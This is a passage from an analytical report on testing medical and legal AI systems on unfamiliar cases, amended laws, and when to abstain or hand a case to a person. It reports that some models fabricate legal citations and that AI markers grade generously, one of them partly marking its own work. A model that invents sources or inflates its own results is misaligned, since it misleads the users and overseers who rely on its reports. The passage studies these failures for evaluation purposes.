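The low overall rate deserves some caution. The target answer was the first option on the list that differed from the model's answer, and some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small change. Most of the models were small or old. In a second test, the researchers added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex, and the answers changed in 20% of comparisons. But the software also gave an age of 45 whenever it found none in the opening line, including in at least one case where the patient was a newborn.

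GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, also did nearly all the marking, including some of its own work. AI markers can be generous. When Afrasyab had four models judge whether 50 medical answers showed enough caution about missing information, they approved between 66% and 84%. The stricter of two independent clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each answer, approved 52%.

### Rare diseases, conflicting conditions and new knowledge

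Most of this research would probably have left out the patient with heart failure, gout and kidney disease. Chen and colleagues used 49 common diseases and list rare diseases and complicated combinations as future work. Clinical studies often exclude such patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), an opinion piece against letting language models triage patients without a clinician, describes two such studies. One required patients to have a single main complaint, and the other used only encounters about a single clinical issue.

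These precautions are reasonable in an early trial, but they limit what the results cover. A certificate based on those results would have to exclude patients with several interacting diseases. There is little direct evidence on rare conditions, though Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which models were least reliable on the rarest and most ambiguous clinical terms.

A model without a search tool also can't easily distinguish a newly named disease from an invented one, because neither appears in its training data. In one set of experiments that the opinion piece describes, researchers slipped invented test results, signs or diagnoses into medical questions. Models accepted the invention and reasoned from it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the precautions. In a separate test of 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71% to 38% when the question contained a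 plausible falsehood.

Training a model to distrust unfamiliar claims would reduce those errors but could create others. Suppose the patient on apixaban writes, "I read last week that my supplement is dangerous with this." If the model distrusts the claim, it might dismiss a true warning, but if it accepts the claim without checking, it might stop the patient's medicine because of a rumour. A doctor would look up the interaction, and a system with access to current drug warnings could do the same.

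Examiners could test this by writing questions from drug warnings issued after the model's training ended, mixing in some invented warnings, and giving the system whatever search tools it will have in the clinic. Running the same questions with the tools switched off would show how much the system's performance depends on them. By the earlier calculation, the system would have to answer 299 independent questions without a mistake to keep the plausible failure rate under 1%, so the examiners would need a large supply of genuine warnings or a less strict target.

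### Real patients and working doctors

Some of the strongest results for AI come from real medical records. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a blinded comparison on emergency department cases in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed attending physicians at every stage of diagnosis measured. The model was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. It also worked from notes written by clinicians, who had already decided what to ask the patient and what to record.

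These systems are much less useful to members of the public. A randomised trial with 1,298 participants tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers entered the full description. When participants described the problem in their own words, they and the chatbot together identified it less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than a control group without AI.

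Unfamiliar cases can't explain the fall of 60 percentage points, because the medical scenarios were the same in both parts of the comparison. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the models often mentioned the right medical condition during the conversation but didn't ask for a missing detail, or the user's final decision didn't reflect the model's suggestion. All three models are now old. A newer one may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would be poor evidence that it does.

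More recent work suggests that gathering information remains a weak point. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 language models on clinical scenarios that unfolded step by step. Given all the relevant facts, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at the start, when they had to list the diseases that might explain the first symptoms. Newer reasoning models did better than older ones, but the gains were small, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

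Models can also commit to a decision when they have too little information. In a study of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, also described by Sivanathan and colleagues, models deferred a decision in 5.2% of cases with a full history and in only 13.8% when the history was 20% complete.

Most trials in clinics have kept a doctor close by. Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 urgent care patients before their appointments while a physician watched and could stop the conversation. The patients had to speak English and be able to use a computer. AMIE then offered possible diagnoses for each patient to discuss with the clinician. The trial shows that such interviews can work under supervision, but it provides little evidence of how AMIE would handle an unusual emergency, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies.

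An evaluation of a more independent primary care system has a similar limitation, since it included only encounters that concerned one issue with a fairly definite diagnosis. Across 1,094 encounters, the system and the clinician agreed on the most likely diagnosis 96.3% of the time when the system's confidence passed a preset level, and 87.0% of the time when it did not. The confidence filter removed most of the diagnoses that reviewers judged unrelated to the correct one. The 87.0% agreement is still quite good, but it comes from the harder cases in a relatively easy set.

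Clinicians don't always catch the failures either. At sixteen primary care clinics in Kenya, a language model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet reviewers found a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of encounters. The most common faults were unsuitable drugs and missing diagnoses. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, fully or in part, in 59% of those cases, or about one encounter in 22. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. These were everyday visits, so a certifier would want to know whether clinicians are better or worse at spotting bad advice in cases unfamiliar to both them and the model.

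A review of 4,609 studies up to late 2025 found only nineteen randomised trials that followed real-world use of medical AI as it happened. Tests built from hospital data are a cheaper substitute. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) built one in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* and found that models were much less accurate on its clinical decisions than on exams. This gap shows that hospital work is harder for models than exams are, but messy records could cause it as easily as unusual patients could.

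### Unfamiliar facts and missing facts

A system may fail because a case is unfamiliar, in which case it needs new knowledge or better reasoning, or because nobody mentioned the crucial fact, in which case it needs to ask better questions. Most of the experiments vary only one of these causes, as the table shows. Its figures come from different models and tests, so readers can use them to see where evidence exists but can't subtract one from another.

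| | The system receives the facts | The system must get the facts from a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly familiar cases | Over 90% correct final diagnoses (Mass General Brigham) | Under 34.5% of conditions identified, by members of the public using a chatbot |
| Deliberately unusual cases | 75% for the best model on questions that punish habit (Shidara and colleagues); both patients right in 16% of pairs for GPT-5 (Chen and colleagues) | None of these studies |

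Medical AI has improved most clearly on problems where the text states the decisive fact and the answer follows in one deduction. There is less evidence of improvement on problems where models must weigh conflicting symptoms or get the facts by questioning a patient, although few researchers have repeated those experiments on models from late 2026.

The patient on apixaban belongs in the empty cell because the danger depends on a discovery made last week and on a supplement that the patient may not think worth mentioning. To fill that cell, researchers could give half of a group of volunteers scripts based on recent drug warnings, and the other half scripts based on interactions that doctors have known about for years. All the volunteers would mention the supplement only if the system asked about it. If the system missed both kinds of interaction equally often, the problem would probably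 be the questions it asks. If it missed mainly the new ones, the problem would be what it knows or can look up.

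## How legal AI performs on unfamiliar cases

The right answer to a tenant's question depends on the state and can change overnight, whereas taking apixaban with the supplement was dangerous before anyone discovered the danger. Tenants also sometimes raise questions that no court has decided. Competent lawyers may disagree about these, and an examiner has no settled answer to grade against.

### Questions no court has decided

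The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a settled core and an uncertain edge. If a statute requires landlords to "deliver" a written notice, handing the tenant a paper notice is in the core of "deliver", and texting a photograph of one is at the edge. Hart thought that existing law does not settle cases at the edge, so the judge has to choose and makes a little new law by doing so.

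Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He cited *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court refused him on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin concluded that law includes principles as well as rules, and that judges should look for the decision that best fits and justifies the earlier ones. He compared them to novelists taking turns to continue the same book. On this view, even a hard case usually has a right answer, though good lawyers may never agree on it.

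On Hart's account, a competent adviser recognizes when settled law does not decide a case, rejects the answers it still rules out, and gives good reasons for choosing among the rest. Two competent advisers could reach opposite results. Dworkin would say that one of them is mistaken, but an examiner who agrees with him can only offer a further argument about which one. On either account, the examiner has to grade the argument rather than the result.

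*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) marks AI systems with the Thai Bar Council's scheme, which gives some credit for reasoning apart from the result. Good reasoning with a wrong result earns 2 to 4 out of 10, more than the 0 or 1 given for a right result with unusable reasoning. An undecided question has no settled right result, so examiners would have to drop the limit of 4 on wrong results. They could instead check whether the answer quotes the governing text, deals with the strongest authority on each side and warns the user that the point is open.

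It is less clear whether examiners would agree with each other. Attorneys who marked AI answers for Drozdov, Chen and colleagues' *Legal Research Bench* (2026) agreed on about 83% of the individual criteria. Agreement on hard cases is probably lower, because that test includes only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a Korean test, also leaves out controversial interpretations. A comparison might work better than a checklist, since lawyers who disagree about who should win may still agree on which of two briefs is stronger. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts assess the same legal work in both ways.

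### Research tools and lawyers

In 2024, the companies behind the main American legal databases advertised AI research tools as avoiding "hallucinations" or offering "hallucination-free" citations. These tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a library for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three such tools. They publicly registered the questions beforehand so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools answered badly.

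An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third. The rates were slightly higher on the 70 questions about recent changes, overruled cases or differences between courts. Many of the errors were subtler than an invented case. For example, Lexis+ AI described a California precedent as good law and supported this by citing the decision that had overruled it.

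The tools have changed since then, but not all newer results are reassuring. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and Hariri (2026) tested commercial tools that survey many states' statutes on one topic, and compared the results with a survey by government attorneys. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, both worse than a standard retrieval system. This task differs from the earlier one, so the figures do not show whether the products have improved.

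AI now compares well with lawyers on ordinary research questions. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, gave the same 200 questions to practising lawyers, three specialist tools and ChatGPT. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the systems equalled or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy. Scott (2025), in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, adds that the lawyers still did better on questions that needed deeper nuance. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the systems also had trouble with questions involving several jurisdictions.

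The company's later test, *Legal Research Bench*, is much stricter. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote or reviewed its 413 questions, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. Drozdov and colleagues let thirteen models search the web and a case-law library, and passed an answer only if it made every point and its sources passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, although it earned 85% of the available marks with partial credit. By 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Vals AI's public *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard, at 55.8%.

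The gap between meeting most of a task's criteria and meeting all of them is wider on longer assignments. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes law-firm tasks such as reviewing a company's contracts before a takeover. The leading system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the individual criteria but fully passed only 20.8% of the tasks. A rule that exempted tools from licensing for passing a public benchmark would have to specify which of these two measures counts. Lawyers did not take either test, so we don't know how many of them would fully pass.

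Averaged over all the models on the leaderboard, 49% of answers on health law passed, but only 16% of those on family law did. Landlord and tenant law is not one of the eight areas. Questions with conflicting authorities were the hardest type, and every model did worse on them. Pass rates on questions about whether a rule was still good law were close to the average, which suggests that a model with a search tool can often check this.

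### Amended and invented statutes

Researchers can invent a statute to make sure that a model has not memorised the answer. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme did this early on and found that GPT-3 did badly on straightforward questions about simple made-up rules. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the more current worry is that a model will read a new rule and still apply the old one.

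*Task Matters* (2025) reports experiments, not specific to law, in which models had to answer from a supplied text. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the text implausibly contradicted what the model had learned. A legal change such as an amended notice period is seldom implausible, so the effect in law may well be smaller. But *TW-LegalBench* describes a Chinese test, LawShift, in which models also relied on outdated law after amendments to the criminal code.

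*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Indian contract law. Three chatbots were right 80% to 100% of the time on two groups of established questions about forming a contract. On ten questions about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Ten questions are too few to rank the chatbots, and these may have been harder for other reasons. Still, the amendment was about eight years old, so developers had plenty of time to include it in the training data.

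The Thai researchers directly measured the effect of using the wrong version of a statute. Their 1,670 cases come from three courts, and for each statute a court relied on, they have both the text in force on the day of the decision and today's text. They gave thirteen models with downloadable weights one text or the other. The wrong version lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 when the legislature had changed the rule that decided the case, but did not lower them when it had only reworded the rule. The size of an edit was a poor predictor of the drop in score, since moving a single cross-reference could change who won.

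A loss of 0.45 points sounds small, partly because many disputes come out the same way under either version of the rule. But a tenant who misses a deadline because of an outdated answer bears the full effect of the error. The citation result is more worrying. On the cases where the rule had changed, the models' accuracy in citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. An amended section usually keeps its number, so a marker who checks only that the citation exists and is relevant will miss the error.

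### What access to current law repairs

AI systems perform much better on legal questions when they have access to legal sources. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.7% of the questions in *Legal Research Bench* without search tools and 42.9% with them. The sources must also include the version of the law that applied at the relevant time. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, asked questions about French tax law at particular dates. A system that searched only the current text never found the applicable version, while one that searched every dated version answered 98.3% of the questions correctly. The first result was almost inevitable given the choice of questions, because the current text contained the answer to only one of them. The second is more informative because it shows that good record-keeping can largely solve the problem of finding the right version.

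Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ranked 33 models that could search the Thai law in force. Six did worse when given the search tool, and four of those never used it. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 7.40 without search and 7.78 with it. It gained little because its training already covered much of Thai law, but that training would not help with an act passed after it ended.

Old court decisions are another source of error. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers checked cite law that has since changed. A tool that looks up precedents about notice periods may therefore find dozens of decisions that correctly applied the old rule, but only one act that replaced it.

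For the first few days after a law changes, there may be no clean text of the new law to look up. Legislatures often publish an amendment as instructions to strike out some words and insert others, and somebody has to merge these changes into the statute. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that language models given this task produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

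A perfect dated library is not enough to determine which version of a law governs a dispute, because an act may contain *transitional provisions*, which set out how it applies to events that straddle its start date. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found that such provisions decided a visible share of Korean cases about whether a firm counts as small or medium-sized. A program that just picks the version in force on the relevant date would get some of these cases wrong.

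A model that finds the right law still has to apply it. When the Thai researchers supplied the exact sections the court had used, the commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. Better access to the law cannot correct the remaining 8% to 28%, although competent lawyers might also disagree on some of those cases.

### Models in the judge's place

Two experiments compare models with real judges. In the first, 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the precedent favoured the defendant and whether he was likeable, which was legally irrelevant. The judges gave the precedent little weight and were kinder to the likeable defendant. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, given the same case materials, followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's likeability, much as law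 students had done.

The second concerns a car accident. Kansas limited compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000 and Nebraska had no limit, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. In half of the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, it sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both people lived. By that measure, 61 federal judges followed the law 52% of the time. In Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs.

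The judges' score may understate their competence. Posner and Saran point out that the South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh several connections, so a judge who chose the place of the accident was not necessarily wrong. The judges also seem to have disliked the limit on compensation, which they applied in 31% of cases when following the law would have meant 46%. The case papers described the victim's injuries in gruesome detail. Hart might say that the judges were using the discretion the standard gave them, and Dworkin might ask whether full compensation was the better reading of the law. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it was highly consistent, but it shows that GPT-5 was right only if the experimenters' reading of the standard is the only acceptable one.

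Results from older models show that an overall score can be misleading. GPT-4.1 also scored about 50%, close to the judges, but it followed the South Dakota standard every time and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the state where the two people lived.

GPT-5's close adherence to the documents it is given also has a drawback. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit on compensation in 2019, after the original experiment, but GPT-5 still applied it in 2025 because the papers stated that it was the law. That was right in the experiment, but a tenant tool that follows its documents as closely will apply a repealed statute if nobody has updated its library.

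Both models also received the facts and both sides' arguments ready-made, which a tool for tenants would not. A human judge will decide the tenant's case, so a tool that predicts the strictly formal result may be a poor guide to the outcome.

### Fabricated citations in court

In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Magesh and colleagues noted a year later that many similar incidents had come to light, and the legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. These incidents show that invented citations can get past a lawyer whose job was to check them, which is evidence against treating a lawyer's signature alone as proof of oversight.

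Counts of court filings that contain AI fabrications cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed. Suppose courts recorded 500 bad filings in a year. If people had used AI for 50,000 filings and the courts caught every bad one, the rate would be 1%. If people had used it for 5 million and the courts caught one bad filing in ten, the rate would be 0.1%. A rising count may equally mean that models are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that judges have started to check.

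The records are also biased towards errors that are easy to spot. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but finding out that a real case no longer applies takes much longer, and an opponent who benefits from that mistake has no reason to mention it.

Controlled tests do measure how often models invent sources, and the rates vary enormously between models. Working from memory on the Thai questions, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of statutes and invented none. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a much smaller model, invented 53% of the sections it cited. Thai statutes differ from American case law, so a certifier couldn't apply either figure to the tenant tool. But because the rates vary so much, a certifier who knows only that a product "uses AI" can infer almost nothing about how often it fabricates sources.

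### A test item for the tenant tool

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test on environmental law, pairs the facts of a real case with the original rule and then with an altered one, and has a correct answer for each. The same idea works for notice periods, but the tool should also have to work out which version of the rule applies.

Take an imaginary state where a landlord who wants to sue over unpaid rent must first serve a notice and wait seven days. An act lengthens the wait to fourteen days for notices served on or after 1 March 2027. The count includes every calendar day, starting on the day after service, and a court must dismiss a suit filed before the period has ended. The testers put the act into the library that the tool searches, next to older decisions that apply the seven-day rule. Three tenants then ask for help:

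| Tenant | Notice | Suit filed | Correct analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Handed over on 2 March | 12 March | Fourteen days, ending on 16 March. The suit is too early, so raise that defence. |
| B | Handed over on 26 February | 8 March | Seven days, ending on 5 March. The suit is in time, so this defence is not available. |
| C | Posted on 26 February, arrived on 2 March | 12 March | Open. The act does not define service by post, and no court has decided the point. |

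If posting counts as service, the old rule applies to C and the suit is in time. If arrival counts, the new rule applies and the suit is too early.

The tool must state the period it used, the last day of that period and its conclusion. Otherwise an examiner could not tell an outdated rule from a counting mistake. The examiner records a label as well as a mark:

| What the tool does | Mark | Label |
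|---|---|---|
| A or B: right period, last day and conclusion | 2 | Correct |
| A or B: refers the tenant to a lawyer although the law is clear | 1 | Unnecessary referral |
| A: uses seven days | 0 | Outdated law |
| B: uses fourteen days | 0 | New law applied too soon |
| A or B: right period, but wrong last day or conclusion | 0 | Correct law, wrongly applied |
| C: explains the open point, keeps the defence in the draft and reaches a lawyer before the answer is due | 2 | Justified referral |
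| C: refers the tenant without explaining why or protecting the defence | 1 | Incomplete referral |
| C: gives a confident answer either way | 0 | Missed open question |

A tool that always uses the old rule gets tenant B's case right and earns 2 marks out of 6. One that always uses the new rule gets tenant A's case right and also earns 2, so a test with only one of these tenants could make either tool look perfect. A tool that sends everyone to a lawyer without explanation earns 3.

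The labels matter more than the total because each calls for a different fix. If the tool used seven days for A, the testers can run the case again with the act pasted into the tenant's question. If the error disappears, the search was at fault. If it remains, the model probably relied on the older decisions instead of the new act. A tool that used fourteen days and still missed the defence needs better reasoning, or a few lines of code to count the days.

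An invented act can't show whether the model keeps applying a rule it memorised in training after the law changes, because the model never memorised the invented act. To test this, as with the drug warnings, the testers would need real amendments passed after the model's training ended. They would need many amendments, because a hundred tenants' cases under one act cover only one change in the law.

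## Recognising an unfamiliar case and passing it to a person

The tenant tool can earn full marks for tenant C without deciding who should win, as long as it explains the open point, protects the defence and reaches a lawyer in time. The handover claim extends this to every case a system can't handle. This is appealing because developers would only need a system that stops when it should, and wouldn't have to foresee each new statute or drug interaction.

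### What declining costs

A system that can decline to answer is a *selective predictor*. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes such a system by its *coverage*, the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk*, the error rate on those cases.

Suppose a prescription system receives 1,000 requests and would get 60 of them wrong. Its developers have it refer the requests with the lowest confidence scores to a physician, who makes mistakes in 5% of the cases that arrive:

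| Requests referred | Coverage | System's errors | Selective risk | Physician's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 | 6.0% | 0 | 60 |
| 100 | 90% | 20 | 2.2% | 5 | 25 |
| 300 | 70% | 8 | 1.1% | 15 | 23 |
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 25 | 30 |

Selective risk falls with each row of the table, but total errors rise at the last step. That step passes 200 more requests to the physician, who gets 10 of them wrong, when the system would have got only 3 wrong. A certifier therefore needs the combined error rate of the system and the physician.

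Selective risk is also an average, so it can be low even when the system fails on the cases that matter most here. If the 20 errors in the second row all involve patients who take apixaban with the supplement, the system has failed to refer any of the patients in danger, even though its selective risk is only 2.2%.

### How a system decides to stop

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the software answers only if the highest one exceeds a limit such as 0.9. With a language model, developers can use the probabilities of the words it produces, or prompt it for a confidence estimate. But these numbers come from the same training as the answers. A model trained on hundreds of earlier renewals may well give "renew" a probability of 0.98 for the apixaban patient.

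A detector of unusual inputs examines the case instead of the answer. A typical detector turns each record into a list of numbers and measures how far a new record is from the nearest training records. It flags the new record if this distance exceeds that of, say, 99% of familiar records held back for comparison. This might catch a scan from a new type of machine, but it would miss the apixaban patient, whose record is close to many others.

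Another method is to put the same case to several models, or several times to one model, and stop if the answers differ. The answers might well differ in Tenant C's case, because the new act supports two readings. They would probably agree in the apixaban case, since models that learned from the same outdated textbooks tend to give the same outdated answer.

Finally, programmers can write fixed rules, such as Utah's ban on renewing controlled substances. These rules apply regardless of the model's confidence, but someone has to write them in advance.

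Detectors that learn only from familiar cases also face a mathematical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that, in general, such a detector can't be guaranteed to come close to the best possible one for whatever unusual inputs turn up later, however much data it learns from. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose some patients take a supplement that could turn out to be harmless or dangerous, and the training records are the same either way. The learner would produce the same detector in both cases, and that detector would be wrong about these patients in one of them.

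Fang and colleagues also found that learning is possible under some conditions, for example when familiar and unusual inputs never overlap, only finitely many inputs exist, and the learner can choose from a rich enough range of detectors. It is plausible that inputs don't overlap when a detector separates lung scans from heart scans, but nobody can check this for discoveries that researchers have yet to make.

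### Conformal prediction

A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the answer is right 90% of the time. *Split conformal prediction* turns such scores into something with a guarantee. The version that Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, apply to medical questions works roughly like this:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that played no part in training, say n = 99. These are the *calibration* cases.
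2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th. Call it q.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than q.

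If q is 0.7, the list contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. Suppose the model gives "renew" 0.60, "change the dose" 0.35 and "stop the drug" 0.05. The list then contains two answers, so the software passes the patient to a physician. If the list had contained only one, the software would have proceeded.

The list will contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces longer lists.

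Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases, so the error rate can be higher among those the software handles alone. If 400 lists in 1,000 contain a single answer and 100 of the 1,000 miss the right one, all 100 misses could be among those 400, for a selective risk of 25%. Likewise, if 2% of patients are unfamiliar cases, the lists could be wrong for every one of them and still meet the 90% target.

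Exchangeability can fail on unfamiliar cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease. The share of lists containing the right answer fell from 97% to 22% when the patients came from another hospital's records. One model listed only one answer for each patient there and was wrong about roughly three in four. Anyone judging it only by the length of its lists would have thought its predictions were highly certain.

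That collapse is a clear warning, but a hospital sees it only after someone has established the right answers for new patients. Detectors that work without those answers are less informative. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard detectors detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of their signal had almost no relation to how badly the guarantee failed. The model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor, and developers can measure that reliance before release.

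If a hospital knows how its patients will differ, it can correct for this by weighting the calibration cases, as Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019. Each case counts in proportion to how much more common its type is in the new setting:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose people over 80 are 5% of the calibration cases and 20% of the new clinic's patients. Each calibration case over 80 then gets a weight of 4 (20/5), and each younger one gets a weight of about 0.84 (80/95). q becomes the 90th percentile of the weighted scores, with the new patient's own weight included. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends a similar adjustment when the mix of diagnoses changes and the hospital knows the new mix.

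The weights correct for a change in the mix of patients, but not for a change in the right answer for a given patient. The apixaban discovery leaves the mix as it was, so every weight stays at 1 and the weighting has no effect. Weighting also can't help if the calibration cases include no patients of the new type, because it only adjusts how much the existing cases count.

### How many local cases a certified threshold needs

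A hospital can also directly limit selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, by labelling some of its own cases and using the results to choose a confidence threshold. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) measured how much a given number of labels helps, using five freely available models that answer questions about medical images. They counted a threshold as certified if, at 95% confidence, it kept selective risk below a stated tolerance.

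With 1,000 labelled questions about scans and X-rays and a tolerance of 20%, the best ready-made confidence measure let only 11.3% of the five models' answers skip review. Another measure let through 6.8% without retraining, but 37.6% when the researchers used half the labels to retrain it and the other half to set its threshold. Pathology images were harder, and even with 2,500 labels, only 11.4% of answers could skip review with retraining and none could without it. With 250 labels or fewer, no threshold qualified for the five models together.

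A 20% error rate would be far too high for prescriptions. At a 10% tolerance, the main experiments produced no certificate for the five models together, though the best single model had 26.9% of its answers certified, compared with 70% at a 20% tolerance. At 5%, the experiments produced no certificate even for a single model. These models answered only 31% to 72% of questions correctly, so stronger ones should do better with the same number of labels.

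Testing many thresholds takes more data than testing one, however good the model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried 100 thresholds, so each had to pass at 99.95% confidence to keep the overall confidence at 95%. By the calculation used earlier for clean records, showing that the error rate is at most 5% then takes at least 149 accepted answers without an error, compared with 59 for a single threshold fixed in advance.

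Using a threshold without certifying it is risky. When researchers chose thresholds only because they had kept errors under 20% on the labelled questions, 409 of 778 exceeded that limit on new questions, compared with 1 of 210 certified thresholds. Even a certified threshold is reliable only while new questions resemble the labelled ones. After a change of scanner or patients, the hospital has to label new cases and certify again.

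### Whether language models stop when they should

Machcha and colleagues removed key details from medical exam questions and gave models the option to abstain. Human reviewers checked a sample and judged that the model should abstain on 78% of the questions. It abstained on only 13% of those, and the reviewers agreed with 71% of its abstentions. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions, in which the model abstained seven times and, by the reviewers' judgement, should have abstained 38 times. Across the wider experiment, neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning helped much.

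The wording of the option also matters. *CLEAR* (2026) added "I don't know" to a set of medical questions, and only 4 of 17 models responded logically. Some abstained less and chose more wrong answers than before. A certifier would have to treat a model's instructions as part of the product, because a small edit to them could change how often the model abstains.

Newer models do better, though not consistently. Afrasyab removed the patient's description from 100 exam questions and offered "not enough information" as an option. Four models from 2026 still chose a medical answer in 10% to 20% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 most often. In open conversations with the second half of the patient's last message deleted, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of confident answers, at 8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest, at 33%. The samples were small, but this change in ranking is a reason to test a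 system in the format in which it will be used. The rates also depended on which model marked the answers, with GPT-5.5's at 14% when it marked its own and 30% when three other companies' models did. Some of these confident answers may have been reasonable, since 14 of the 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab checked were still answerable.

Models that reason better are not reliably better at abstaining, or declining to answer when they should. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a test of 20 models in which training to reason made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. But reasoning models were the best at choosing "None of the other answers" in the medical exam experiments, so the effect probably depends on the task. Developers can also train a separate program to decide which answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), this let a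 model answer more trivia questions with fewer errors, but the researchers do not treat that as evidence that it would abstain reliably on other kinds of question.

The clearest legal evidence comes from a test in which the right answer was sometimes missing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions, each citing an earlier case, and asked them to choose from a list what that case had decided. In 1,670 excerpts, Demir replaced the right option with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked one of the wrong decisions in 38% to 86% of those excerpts. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best systems may well make this mistake less often.

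Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious wrongly picked a precedent 30% of the time, but it also rejected the right one in 26% of the excerpts that contained it.

Requiring two models to agree worked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong precedent in 18.4% of all excerpts. When the software accepted its answer only if a second model gave the same one, that rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of excerpts sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check, and Demir knows of no measurement of this for legal research. The experiment also leaves out precedents that a later court has overruled, a situation closer to the apixaban problem.

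### The person who receives the case

A referral helps only if somebody has time to review it. Suppose a service handles 10,000 prescription renewals a month and refers 2% of them to a physician. At six minutes each, the referrals take 20 hours. If a new drug warning raises the referral rate to 20%, they take 200 hours, while the physicians are still reading the warning. Legal tools for tenants face the same surge when a statute changes, and their users have court deadlines.

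The physician also needs the right information. If the patient never mentioned the supplement, the file the software prepared won't include it, and the physician will probably approve the renewal. The software should therefore give the physician its reason for stopping and a way to contact the patient.

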